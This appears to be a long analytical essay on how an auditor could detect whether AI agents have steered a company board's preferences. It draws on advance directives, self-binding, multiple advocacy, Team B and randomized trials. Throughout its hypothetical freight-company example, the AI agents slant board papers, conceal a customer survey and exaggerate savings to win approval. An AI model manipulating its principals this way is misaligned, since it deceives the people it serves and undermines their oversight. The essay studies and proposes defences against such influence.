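Philosophers have debated earlier wishes most closely in the case of advance directives, the instructions people leave for their medical care in case they become unable to decide. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant 2024) recounts the case of Margo, an Alzheimer's patient who could not remember her caretakers' names but was cheerful and enjoyed reading and painting. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, years earlier, had asked doctors not to prolong her life if she developed dementia.

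Dworkin (1986) argues in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* that such a wish should prevail. If the reason to respect people's decisions is that they usually know their own interests best, a directive has little weight, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never experienced. Dworkin prefers the view that autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own values, even unwisely. Someone who writes a directive is deciding what kind of life she wants to have led, and he argues that this decision keeps its authority after she can no longer make another like it. He calls this precedent autonomy.

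Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one, and who then pleads for blood when he needs it to survive. If the man is of sound mind, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if everyone is confident that he will be appalled the next day. If he pleads only because an accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled on recovering, Dworkin would refuse. The earlier decision therefore prevails only if the person has lost the capacity to make a new one and did not change his mind before losing it.

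The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that carers have to decide what is best for the patient from now on. She argued in 1986 that satisfying interests the patient no longer has achieves nothing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. Dworkin answers that some interests don't depend on the person experiencing their fulfilment. For example, it makes sense to preserve a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser maintains that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She also doubts that people can foresee such a life well enough to write instructions for it, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*.

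In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska disputes where Dworkin draws the line, arguing that a patient may still have values even when she is too confused to act on them. Sergeant repeats Jaworska's example of a woman who could not name the day of the week or find the bathroom, but volunteered for research because she thought she should help others. Jaworska would let such present values override earlier ones and have other people help the patient act on them.

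None of these arguments supports binding the freight board. Its directors can still make decisions, so even by Dworkin's standard their year-three vote replaces the resolution. To apply his argument to them, an auditor would have to claim that two years of slanted papers had left them something like deranged, which is hard to believe.

Karin Jongsma's argument, which Sergeant tries to refute, is closer to the board's situation. She holds that people with dementia do not choose to give up the values they lose, so their remaining values should not outrank their earlier ones. Dunne, the director who stopped caring about customer hardship, never decided to stop either. Sergeant replies that people get most of their values from parents, teachers and chance, and that others respect those values because the person affirms them. He imagines Carl, who based a wish about his own care on his grandmother's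 dementia. After a car crash, Carl forgets her dementia and no longer holds the wish. When his doctor reminds him of the wish, Carl rejects it, and Sergeant thinks the doctor should accept this. This may be right for Carl's care, but it would not help an auditor, because affirming a value is just another form of present endorsement.

### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit's example, first given in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), concerns someone who remains competent throughout. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she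 should think of him as someone else. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) notes that most people think someone of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him. Similarly, if a general orders an attack and tells his troops to disregard any later order, they should still retreat if he later orders it. The wife can consistently refuse her husband only if she believes she made her promise to somebody else. Parfit thinks this belief is intelligible because he thinks a person's survival over time consists of connections, such as memory, character and intention, that can weaken by degrees. She may see her middle-aged husband as a later self who has no power to release her.

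A serious drawback of using her promise as a model for a baseline is that it treats every change of mind alike. If her husband had learned that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, she would still have to refuse him.

The idea of successive selves fits a board more literally, since its members are replaced. But Parfit says people can promise to help someone else's later selves more easily than they can bind their own. The year-one directors may therefore be unable to bind their successors. The company could, however, promise regional councils that it would keep the depots open, and then only the councils could release it from that promise. An auditor could use the promise to determine what the company owed, which may differ from what its principals want.

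### What psychiatric patients say about binding themselves

Some people with severe mental illness want others to overrule them during a crisis. In a self-binding directive, a patient consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that patients can't revoke these directives in the circumstances for which they wrote them, and that Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that someone who knows mania will almost certainly do her enormous damage may rationally prefer that people she trusts enforce treatment, however traumatic.

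The charity Bipolar UK surveyed its mailing list in 2017, and 932 people with bipolar disorder completed the survey. About 77% favoured a statement that would hold them to their care plan even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reasons that 565 of the respondents gave.

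| View of self-binding | People | Most common reason or concern |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts their thinking (89% of this group) |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | Practical problems in writing or applying a directive (97%) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical problems (51%) |

Of those against, 40% said their thinking when ill was still valid. A common practical worry was that people might change their minds while well and forget to update the document. Only four respondents mentioned undue influence from family, clinicians or others.

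The support is striking, but the survey measured opinions and doesn't show whether such directives work. The response rate was under 6%, most respondents were white British women, and the question began with the statement that some people thought the idea was good.

Many respondents had been through several episodes and knew how their thinking changed. They expected to recover and be able to judge whether the directive had helped them. A director has no such experience of her preferences being shaped, and may never return to a state in which she can judge it. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier paper on the same survey, found that interest in self-binding was associated with trust in mental health services. A board that wants to bind itself because it distrusts its agents could not sensibly rely on those agents to enforce the commitment.

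### The argument for earlier wishes

The case for using earlier wishes as the baseline depends on four premises:

1. At some date, the organization had not yet shaped what its principals wanted.
2. A record from that date shows what they wanted.
3. The organization may have caused later changes in their wishes.
4. A wish that the organization could not have shaped is a better standard for judging it than one that it could.
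5. So an auditor should measure drift against the earlier wish.

Critics of the first premise can object that something shaped the earlier wishes too. Ulysses got his plan from Circe, and the year-one directors' wishes may already have adapted to the network they had. But the baseline only has to be free of influence from the organization being audited. An auditor could still use a resolution that reflected the previous managers' prejudices to see what the agents had changed. This reply fails for a company that has used AI agents since its founding, because it has no earlier date to go back to.

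The second premise is often false because boards write short resolutions. "Keep all twelve depots open" does not settle whether a depot with one employee and one delivery a week counts as open. Whoever interprets the record therefore gains power, as Seip's remark suggests. If the agents interpret it, they could run twelve nearly empty sheds and report full compliance. Like Spinoza's ministers, they could also refuse the present board's orders and claim to be obeying an earlier board.

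The third premise is hard to deny, but it is also weak. It says only that the organization may have caused the change.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a wish can be independent of the organization and still be a bad guide. The year-one directors may have known less, circumstances may have changed, and the owners may have appointed new directors because they wanted a different policy. These objections count against treating the earlier wish as decisive, though they don't make it useless.

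### Rule, presumption or evidence

An auditor could give the board's earlier wish one of three weights. As a binding rule, it remains the baseline whatever the board says later. As a presumption, it remains the baseline until the board justifies a change. As evidence, it only gives the auditor a reason to investigate, and the board's present wish is the baseline.

Suppose boards reverse 100 earlier decisions, 60 for good reasons and 40 because their agents steered them. Suppose also that 80% of the good changes and 30% of the steered ones pass the test of justification.

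| Strength | Good changes accepted | Steered changes counted as drift | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Presumption | 48 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 76 |
| Mere evidence, with no further inquiry | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |

With this test, the presumption gives the most correct verdicts if between about 27% and 78% of changes are good. Below that range the binding rule does better, and above it the auditor should accept the board's present wish. Nobody knows what share of changes are good for boards that rely on AI agents. The auditor has more reason to use a presumption for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as selling a depot, even if most changes are good, because missing a steered decision does more harm than questioning a good one.

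*Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* defends something like the weakest of these positions, treating dementia patients' earlier wishes as informative rather than prescriptive. Dworkin also describes a view that treats a past decision only as evidence of what the person wants now. The freight directors have just voted, so nobody needs the old resolution to find out what they want now. It is useful as evidence because it shows that something changed between the two votes.

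Each of these positions concerns the auditor's verdict, and none has to stop the board from acting. The auditor could report the closures as drift from the year-one wish while the company carried them out. The directors could still change their minds, but the new vote alone would not show that the organization had stayed on course.

### A record the auditor could use

A presumption works only if the auditor can tell a justified change from an unjustified one, and for this he needs the board's reasons as well as its wish. In year one, the freight board might have recorded the following:

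| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wish | Keep all twelve depots staffed, with deliveries five days a week. |
| Cost accepted | Up to 2 million a year in lost profit. |
| First reason | Customers in these regions have no other carrier. |
| Second reason | The company belongs to its regions and owes them a presence. |
| When the wish lapses | The depots cost more than the limit for two years running, for reasons outside the company's control. |

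In year three, the auditor can compare the board's case for closure with these entries. If the directors cite a loss of 1.5 million a year, they have ignored the record, because the earlier board accepted a larger loss. If the depots have cost 5 million a year for two years because fuel prices rose, the wish no longer applies under the terms the earlier board set. If another carrier now serves the same customers equally well, the directors have answered the first reason but not the second.

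The directors might instead say that they no longer think the company owes its regions anything, which rejects the second reason without answering it. People can change their values for good reasons without learning new facts, so the auditor can't tell from the record whether the directors have grown wiser or absorbed the outlook of their papers. But the auditor can use the record to identify exactly which change to examine with historical tests like Christman's.

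Without the clause about the company's control, the agents could bring about the lapse themselves, for instance by postponing repairs. The record could also list the kinds of influence the board would welcome, which would help an auditor apply Christman's 1991 test to directors such as Dunne.

### Choosing the date

The record should date from before the agents began writing about the subject, but after the directors knew enough to have a view worth keeping. These requirements can conflict. If the agents wrote the paper for the year-one meeting, even the resolution from that meeting is suspect, and each director's private notes from before she read the paper would be better evidence.

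Someone also has to choose the date of the wishes that count, and that choice can decide the verdict. Suppose the board wanted twelve depots in year one, eight in year two and four in year three. Keeping four depots would depart a lot from the year-one wish, less from the year-two wish, and not at all from the year-three wish. The board should therefore fix the date before anyone knows which result that date will favour.

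Renewing the record every year would keep it current, but would also let gradual shaping go undetected. If the directors' weight on regional service falls from 0.60 to 0.40 in four equal yearly steps, an auditor who allows a change of 0.05 a year will never object. He can avoid this by keeping the first record and comparing each renewal with it.

### Who may lift the binding

The presumption in favor of the old wish has no force if the same majority that wants to close the depots can declare that wish obsolete. Requiring a larger majority helps against a narrow or hasty vote, but does little against the organization's shaping of its directors' preferences, because all seven directors read the same papers. The six-to-one vote for closure would meet almost any threshold short of unanimity.

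The Russian gave the power to his wife, who had heard his reasons from him directly. The nearest equivalent for the freight company might be a former director who helped write the resolution and no longer reads the agents' papers. She would understand what the earlier board meant, but she might also be attached to her own decision, and nobody elected her to run the company. Her power could be limited to certifying that the board had addressed each recorded reason, whether or not she agreed with its conclusions. The owners could overrule her, though they may depend on reports from the same agents.

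A compulsory delay, one of the devices on Elster's list, is less intrusive. It would have worked for Ulysses because his ship was moving away from the song. But freight directors who waited six months before confirming the closures would read two more quarterly papers from the same agents.

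## Advice the organization does not control

The freight directors would gain more from a six-month delay if they spent it taking advice from someone other than the agents. The advice has to come through an independent channel, a source whose content, staff and funding the organization does not control. The directors' preferences after hearing it could serve as a second baseline, which, unlike the year-one resolution, leaves them free to change their minds. An auditor would compare their six-to-one vote for closing eight depots with their vote after the outside advice, and investigate any difference.

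Outside advice helps most when principals don't know about some of their options or hold false beliefs. It may do little if their wishes have already changed. Dunne no longer cares much about customer hardship, so the customer survey would probably not move her, whoever showed it to her. A second adviser can also add nothing, or introduce its own bias.

### When a second adviser helps

In Crawford and Sobel's model, an owner gets only vague reports from a single adviser who wants more spending than she does. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert who speaks after the first. The owner always benefits from consulting both experts if they lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean in the same direction. Even with opposed experts, one round of reports never reveals everything, though a longer debate in which they can rebut each other may bring out the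 full truth. By this reasoning, a freight board gains nothing from a second planning agent that also wants to cut costs, but it could learn from an advocate for regional customers who is just as biased the other way.

An owner may be able to discourage exaggeration by having two advisers report simultaneously. If both want more spending than she does, she can believe whichever gives the lower figure, so neither gains by exaggerating alone. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) shows that this method fails if the advisers sometimes make honest mistakes or if they agree beforehand to exaggerate together.

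The owner's prospects are much better if the decision has two dimensions. Suppose the freight company's depots need 10 million and its vans need 6 million. The agents and a regional council both know this, but the board doesn't. The agents want to spend 1 million less than necessary on depots and 1 million more than necessary on vans. The council wants to spend 1 million more than necessary on depots but, like the board, only what is necessary on vans.

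The board asks the agents how much the depots need, and asks the council only how much more or less the vans need. The agents answer 10, the council answers "4 less", and the board spends 10 on the depots and 6 on the vans. The agents would like to understate the depots' needs, but the board works out the van budget from the same figure, so a lower answer would also cut the van budget. The last column is the sum of the squared distances from the 9 and 7 that the agents want.

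| Agents' report on depots | Spent on depots | Spent on vans | Agents' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 (the truth) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 11 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

The council has no reason to lie either, because its answer affects only the van budget, on which it agrees with the board.

The method requires both advisers to know the truth and the board to know which way each one leans. Their biases must not lie along the same line. A second adviser who wanted the same shift as the agents but twice as large would be useless, and so would one who wanted exactly the reverse. The version published in 2002 shows that full revelation is generally possible however large the conflict of interest. With losses like those in the table, the advisers can't gain by colluding. But each answer gives information the other doesn't, so the board can't catch an honest mistake by comparing the two.

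### Advisers who look for evidence

These advisers already know the facts, but most advisers have to find them. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why one agent will rarely look for both sides of a case. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarizes the argument, an employer can verify decisions more easily than evidence, so it ties rewards to decisions. If an agent finds an argument for a change and another against it, the two cancel out, and the agent earns no more than if it had found neither. If the freight company rewards its agents whenever the board approves a closure, an agent that has found a reason to close a depot can only lose by looking for a reason to keep it. The remedy is to have a second agent look for arguments on the other side and reward it when the decision goes that way.

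Many European governments prepare budgets this way, with spending ministries arguing for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Beniers and colleagues show that taking turns makes the agents cheaper to motivate, but it either slows the decision or leaves less time for each search. They assume that agents can't forge or conceal evidence, whereas the freight company's agents concealed evidence when they left out the survey.

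Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study several persuaders who choose what evidence to produce but must report it honestly. Competition can leave the listener with more or less information than collusion would. It never leaves her with less if each persuader can add to what the others disclose and so reach any feasible result that is more informative.

The list of eight depots, four of them failing, shows why this condition matters. The directors close a group if at least half its depots are failing. Suppose a customers' association can see every traffic figure and wants as few closures as possible.

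| Latest disclosure | Depots still in doubt | Of which failing | Depots the board would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents list eight depots | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Association names one that is failing | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Agents name one that is sound | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Association names a second failing depot | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Agents name a second sound depot | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Association names a third failing depot | 3 | 1 | 3 |
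| Agents name a third sound depot | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Association names the fourth failing depot | 1 | 0 | 4 |

When the association names a failing depot, the others look safer, and the agents respond by naming a sound one. Each side gains from every disclosure it makes, and the board closes exactly the four depots it should. If the association had seen only the agents' list, the exchange would have stopped at the first row. In a laboratory test, Wu and Ye (*Competition in Persuasion*) found that two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did.

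### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that presidents organize this kind of disagreement. The president would have to make sure that somebody argues for each serious option, compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they affect the decision.

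George has a custodian run this system, the president's special assistant for national security. He says the custodian should not also advise the president, defend policy in public, guard the president's political power or carry out decisions. The freight company's agents break this rule, since they assemble the board's papers, recommend plans and carry them out. The requirement about resources would be hard to meet, because the agents can write a hundred pages in the time a customers' association takes to schedule a meeting.

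Destler (1972), in *Multiple Advocacy*, replied that George defined the custodian's role carefully but paid little attention to how the custodian would get the power to perform it. Moens, in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, studied the Carter presidency and found that the system failed when the custodian disregarded open participation and the free flow of information. Destler also quotes Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's adviser, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers, and will hesitate to overrule a cabinet officer whose pride is at stake. A board does not have this reason to hesitate when overruling an AI agent.

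### Team B

A 1976 American experiment shows how an outside view can have its own bias. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of private citizens, believed official estimates had understated the growth of Soviet strategic weapons. George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to let three outside panels, known together as Team B, examine the same data as the agencies' analysts. Members of the board helped choose the panels.

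The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) approved of the idea but found mixed results. The two panels on technical questions had a genuine exchange with the agencies and made useful criticisms. The panel on Soviet objectives represented one segment of opinion, so its outcome was "predetermined". The agencies also sent relatively junior specialists to debate prominent experts, and somebody leaked a one-sided account to the press.

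Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to find out why the estimates had been misleading should naturally consist of people who doubted them. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate, and the committee had declined to ask. He pointed out that analysts had repeatedly underestimated how long the Soviet missile build-up would continue.

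Wallop was right that accuracy matters, but Team B's estimates were poor too. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. According to Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, there were 235. Team B also suggested that a lack of evidence for a new submarine detection system might mean the system was already in use, much as analysts later reasoned about Iraq's weapons. Its report emphasized the view that Moscow was seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) disputes that view and notes that Team B's conclusions influenced later official estimates. Team B still has defenders, including the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group. In *From the Archives* (2025), the institute published extracts from the report and argued that some of the faults Team B identified,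 such as studying each weapons programme in isolation, persist.

A president who read the official estimate and then the panel's report might well have changed his mind, but that would not have shown that the estimate misled him. Likewise, if the freight board's two votes differ, the auditor learns only that the two sources of advice lead to different decisions, and still has to find out which source was at fault.

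### Permanent outsiders and appointed critics

The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 as a permanent source of outside advice, so that it would not have to rely on the president's budget staff for figures. Congress funds the office, and congressional leaders appoint its director. The office estimates what bills would cost and makes no policy recommendations, so it has less opportunity than Team B had to replace one view of what to want with another. A freight board could hire two or three people on the same terms to estimate the cost of the agents' plans and of any alternative a director asks about.

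Having an insider argue the other side takes fewer resources. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that a devil's advocate, who criticizes a plan without offering another, led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared three kinds of devil's advocate with people who sincerely disagreed, and found that the sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions from their groups than any of the three.

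An AI agent that the company has told to attack another agent's plan is also playing a role, and the directors know it. Schwenk's evidence suggests that such an agent is worth having. But these experiments used human critics, and an AI critic may run on the same model as the agent it criticizes.

### Independence between AI systems

An AI adviser's independence depends on where its data comes from, who chooses its questions, who pays for it, and which models it was derived from.

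| Condition | What the outside adviser needs | How the freight company could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Figures that the agents did not collect or filter | It reads only the tables in the board paper. |
| Questions | Freedom to decide what to examine | The agents ask it to check their arithmetic. |
| Funding | Money that management cannot withdraw | Its fee counts toward the agents' cost target. |
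| Model lineage | A different developer, base model and source of training examples | It is the planning agent under another name. |

The last condition is the hardest to meet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Such agreement was more common if the models shared a developer or base architecture, or if both were accurate. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

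*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. If $n$ equally good advisers have errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

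Three advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduce the error by 32%. If the correlation is 0.77, three advisers reduce it by 8%, and no number of advisers can reduce it by more than 12%.

The 0.77 figure probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because three forecasters who all gave an event its correct probability of 80% would still err together whenever it didn't happen. Even so, a freight board that replaced one AI adviser with three from different companies should not expect three independent opinions.

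Separate data alone doesn't solve this problem. The World Economic Forum commentary *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), by the strategist Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, argues that companies using similar models can develop similar assumptions and blind spots even if their data differs.

### An organization that plans for the second opinion

The agents may also adapt to the outside adviser. Liu and Sinchaisri model a decision maker who sometimes checks her adviser's figure with a personal AI. The adviser can predict that AI's answer, perhaps by asking the same product the same question. If the answer will be $s$, the best recommendation for an adviser with target $r$ becomes

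$$a = i + \frac{r-i}{w} + \Delta\,(r-s).$$

The first two terms add up to the exaggeration that works on a person who starts from an estimate $i$, gives advice a weight $w$ and hears from nobody else. The last term offsets the personal AI's influence, and $\Delta$ grows with the chance that she consults that AI.

Suppose a director correctly believes that closing a depot would save 100, and her personal AI will confirm it. The organization's agents want her to conclude that it would save 130. She gives equal weight to every figure she has, including her own.

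| How often she consults the AI | Agents' figure | Her final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 160 | 130 |
| Always | 190 | 130 |
| Half the time, at random | 169 | 135 without the AI, 123 with it |

Always checking with a predictable AI doesn't help the principal at all. If she checks at random, the agents miss their target, but her estimates still average 129, so random checking hinders the agents more than it protects her.

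She would be better protected if she asked why one source had told her 190 and the other 100, which the decision maker in this model never does. Penalizing the agents for exaggeration would also help. In an extension of the model, an adviser penalized for departing from a reference figure gives advice closer to that figure. The freight company could impose such a penalty by comparing each forecast with later results and replacing agents whose forecasts were consistently too high.

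In some rounds of their City Manager Game, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code of four to ten characters within a time limit of eight or ten seconds. Some didn't try, and others failed. A board that wants its directors to read outside advice should send it with the agents' paper.

### Delay, conflict and the agreeable adviser

Outside advice takes time, and the agents may control what happens to the depots in the meantime. It can also leave part-time directors with two conflicting forecasts and no good way to choose between them.

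Principals who seek outside advice may choose the adviser who agrees with them. Suppose a board favours the wrong plan, and each outside adviser independently gets such questions right 70% of the time. If the board consults three, the chance that at least one supports its mistake is $1-0.7^3$, or 66%. If it consults ten, the chance is 97%. Few boards would pay ten consultants, but any director can ask ten chatbots in an afternoon. An auditor should find out how many advisers the board consulted, including those it ignored. The board could also commit to one adviser before hearing the advice, or let the owners choose.

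An adviser who shares the board's outlook can still be the right choice. Park and Squintani (2024) consider a leader choosing between two advisers. One is close to her own views but has information that is imprecise or overlaps with hers, while the other is more biased but has better or more independent information. The more biased adviser knows more that is new to her but has more reason to distort it.

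### Working from the organization's own data

Most outside advisers have to get much of their data from the organization they are checking. Team B worked from the agencies' intelligence, and budget offices need figures from government departments. In 2012 Kevin Page, Canada's parliamentary budget officer, asked departments for details of planned spending cuts, and many refused. He went to the Federal Court, which dismissed the case in 2013.

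An adviser who depends on the agents' data can still correct a good deal. He could reissue the depot list with a 15% threshold, restore an option the agents dropped, or describe the closures in terms of depots kept as well as depots lost. He could also find the missing survey if he can search the working files himself, but probably not if the agents choose the files for him.

The adviser can't correct figures that the agents recorded wrongly or supply ones they never collected. An error in the traffic data would affect his advice as well as theirs, and the board might take the agreement between him and the agents as confirmation. He can reduce this risk by checking a sample. Suppose the figures are badly wrong for three of the twelve depots. If he picks four at random and counts the lorries himself, he has about a 75% chance of visiting at least one of the three.

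The principal can't learn from the lorries what customers would lose if a depot closed. He could phone fifty customers and ask, though he might have to get their numbers from the agents.

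## Measuring how far an organization has moved its principals

If the outside adviser reaches those fifty customers, he can write the freight board a second paper on the depots. An auditor can then estimate the difference between what the board endorses on the organization's papers and what it would endorse on some other basis:

$$\Delta = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{organization's paper}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{other basis}).$$

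An auditor can measure how far the agents moved the board by comparing its current wishes with its wishes at an earlier date, or with what it wants when given a different wording, a fuller account of how its view arose, or a paper from somebody else. Each comparison can give a different number, so an auditor who reports that the agents moved the board by 18 points also has to say which one they used. All figures for the freight company below are invented.

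### Asking in another frame

The easiest check is to reword the question. The auditor gives some directors a paper with the number of depots kept and gives the rest the same paper with the number lost. Showing both versions to the same director works less well because she may remember her first answer and stick to it.

This check can show that votes depend on wording. It misses a false figure, a missing option or a change in what the directors want, because both versions contain the same figures and options and go to the same directors. Dunne, who no longer cares much about customer hardship, would vote for closure with either wording.

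The auditor should not ask the agents to write the second version. Röttger and colleagues found that explicitly telling an AI writing assistant to preserve each writer's position on an issue did not significantly reduce its tendency to make people sound more extreme. Agents that tried to restate their own case neutrally might also keep the slant.

### Opening a sealed record

The auditor can also compare the directors' present answers with ones they wrote down before the agents began briefing them. He needs a sealed record that neither the directors nor the agents can see or alter, because the directors' memories are unreliable. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports an experiment in which researchers misled people about their earlier answers. When people failed to notice the change, they later misreported their original answer 70% of the time, compared with 19% for answers the researchers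 had left alone. A director whose agents keep telling her that she always had doubts about the depots may come to remember having had them.

A sealed record shows that a wish has changed but not what changed it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment with a similar baseline. People judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy in 150 trials before they saw any answers from a biased AI system. Later they changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed with them, and 0.3% when it agreed. But their judgments had already shifted slightly during those first trials, without any AI.

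Directors' views can also shift for reasons unrelated to the agents, so the auditor needs a comparison group. Suppose the freight directors' weight on regional service falls from 0.60 to 0.40 in two years, while at a similar company with human planners it falls from 0.60 to 0.50. About half of the freight directors' shift would then probably have happened without the agents.

### Telling directors how their view arose

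In the third check, the auditor tells the directors which plans the agents dropped and which survey they left out, then asks the directors to vote again. If support for the closures collapses, the influence depended on the directors' ignorance, which Colburn treats as the sign that an influence undermines autonomy. If support holds, the directors may have good reasons for their view, or the influence may have survived the disclosure.

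Influence often survives corrections and warnings. *Does truth matter to voters?* describes an experiment with an invented news report about a robbery. The report first stated that the police suspected Aboriginal Australians, and later withdrew the claim. Readers still relied on the claim when they answered questions about the robbery, although most remembered the correction. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, warnings did not reduce the biased assistants' influence. Writers also did not edit an AI's text more often when Röttger and colleagues made them acknowledge a notice about its distortions.

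However, *Debriefing works* reports that researchers successfully retracted misinformation after a study of fake news. It also distinguishes memory from belief, since people may remember an event they no longer believe happened. The auditor should therefore ask directors what they now think of the closures, because a director who can still recite the agents' loss figures may no longer believe them.

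### Drawing lots for the board's papers

The strongest of the four checks is a randomized experiment. Suppose the freight board makes 120 decisions a year, and the agents write a paper on each. The auditor then draws lots to choose 60 decisions for which the board receives the agents' paper. For the other 60, it receives a paper on the same proposal from an independent channel. Because he draws lots after the agents have finished, they can't take more care over the papers he will test. The votes are real, so the directors have no reason to treat them as an exercise.

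| Paper the board received | Decisions | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' | 60 | 55 | 92% |
| Independent | 60 | 44 | 73% |

The difference is 18 percentage points. Luck could account for part of it, if the draw happened to give the agents' group more of the easy decisions. The usual formula for a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true difference in about 95 of 100 such experiments, gives

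$$0.183 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.917 \times 0.083}{60} + \frac{0.733 \times 0.267}{60}} = 0.183 \pm 0.132,$$

or about 5 to 32 points. The source of the paper therefore probably matters, but the auditor can't tell whether it decides one vote in twenty or nearly one in three. With half as many decisions and the same approval rates, the interval would run from just below zero to 37 points.

About 11 of the 55 approvals seem to depend on who wrote the paper, though nothing in the data identifies which 11. Equal totals in the two groups could also hide an effect, for example if the agents' papers won approval for more closures but fewer repairs. The auditor should sort the decisions by type before the draw and compare the two groups within each type.

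*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a judge who set bail for people after their arrest. The judge received a report with an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. In 1,891 cases, the judge required no cash bail for 74% of people with the report and 75% without it. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of every arrest, and sometimes heard more from the lawyers. A board that gets all its information from one briefing paper could easily depend on it more than the judge depended on the report.

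### Why one vote is not enough

The auditor can't use this method on the depot vote alone. Suppose he gives the agents' paper to four directors and the independent one to the other three, and the vote is six to one. If the choice of paper made no difference, the lone dissenter would still be among those three directors three times in seven. If the vote were five to two, both dissenters would be among those three by chance one time in seven.

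Directors also talk to each other. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) describes experiments in which state legislators received research reports on randomly chosen bills. The reports affected the recipients' officemates about 80% as much as the recipients themselves. If a report raised support by ten points among its readers and eight among their officemates, comparing the two groups would show an effect of only two points.

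Even a whole legislature may be too small a sample to measure how far an organization has moved its principals. In an experiment reported in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson gave a random half of New Mexico's legislators the results of opinion surveys in their districts. Alexander Coppock later concluded that the information had spread to other legislators and affected their votes. After correcting a coding error, he withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2017) because the experiment was too small to support it.

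### When one decision affects the next

Giving all seven directors the same paper on each decision prevents those who read one version from influencing those who read another. But the same directors vote on all 120 decisions, so what they read in March can affect how they vote in June.

Suppose the board would approve 92% of proposals in a year of reading only the agents' papers, and 60% in a year of reading only independent ones. In a mixed year, it approves 91% of proposals with the agents' papers, and habits it picks up from those papers raise its approval of proposals with independent papers to 73%. The auditor then finds a difference of 18 points when the full effect is 32. A mixed year could also overstate the effect, if directors who received only the agents' papers would grow tired of them and start ignoring them.

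In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that most studies of judges treat willingness to follow an algorithm as fixed. Imai and colleagues tested for spillover between their judge's cases and found none, but according to Wang and Baiocchi, they acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

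Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomizing the decision makers instead of the decisions. Some have the algorithm's help throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it partway through. The auditor could use this design to compare boards that had just lost their agents' papers with boards that had never had them. The comparison would show whether long exposure had changed how directors vote without the papers, which is what he most wants to know about Dunne.

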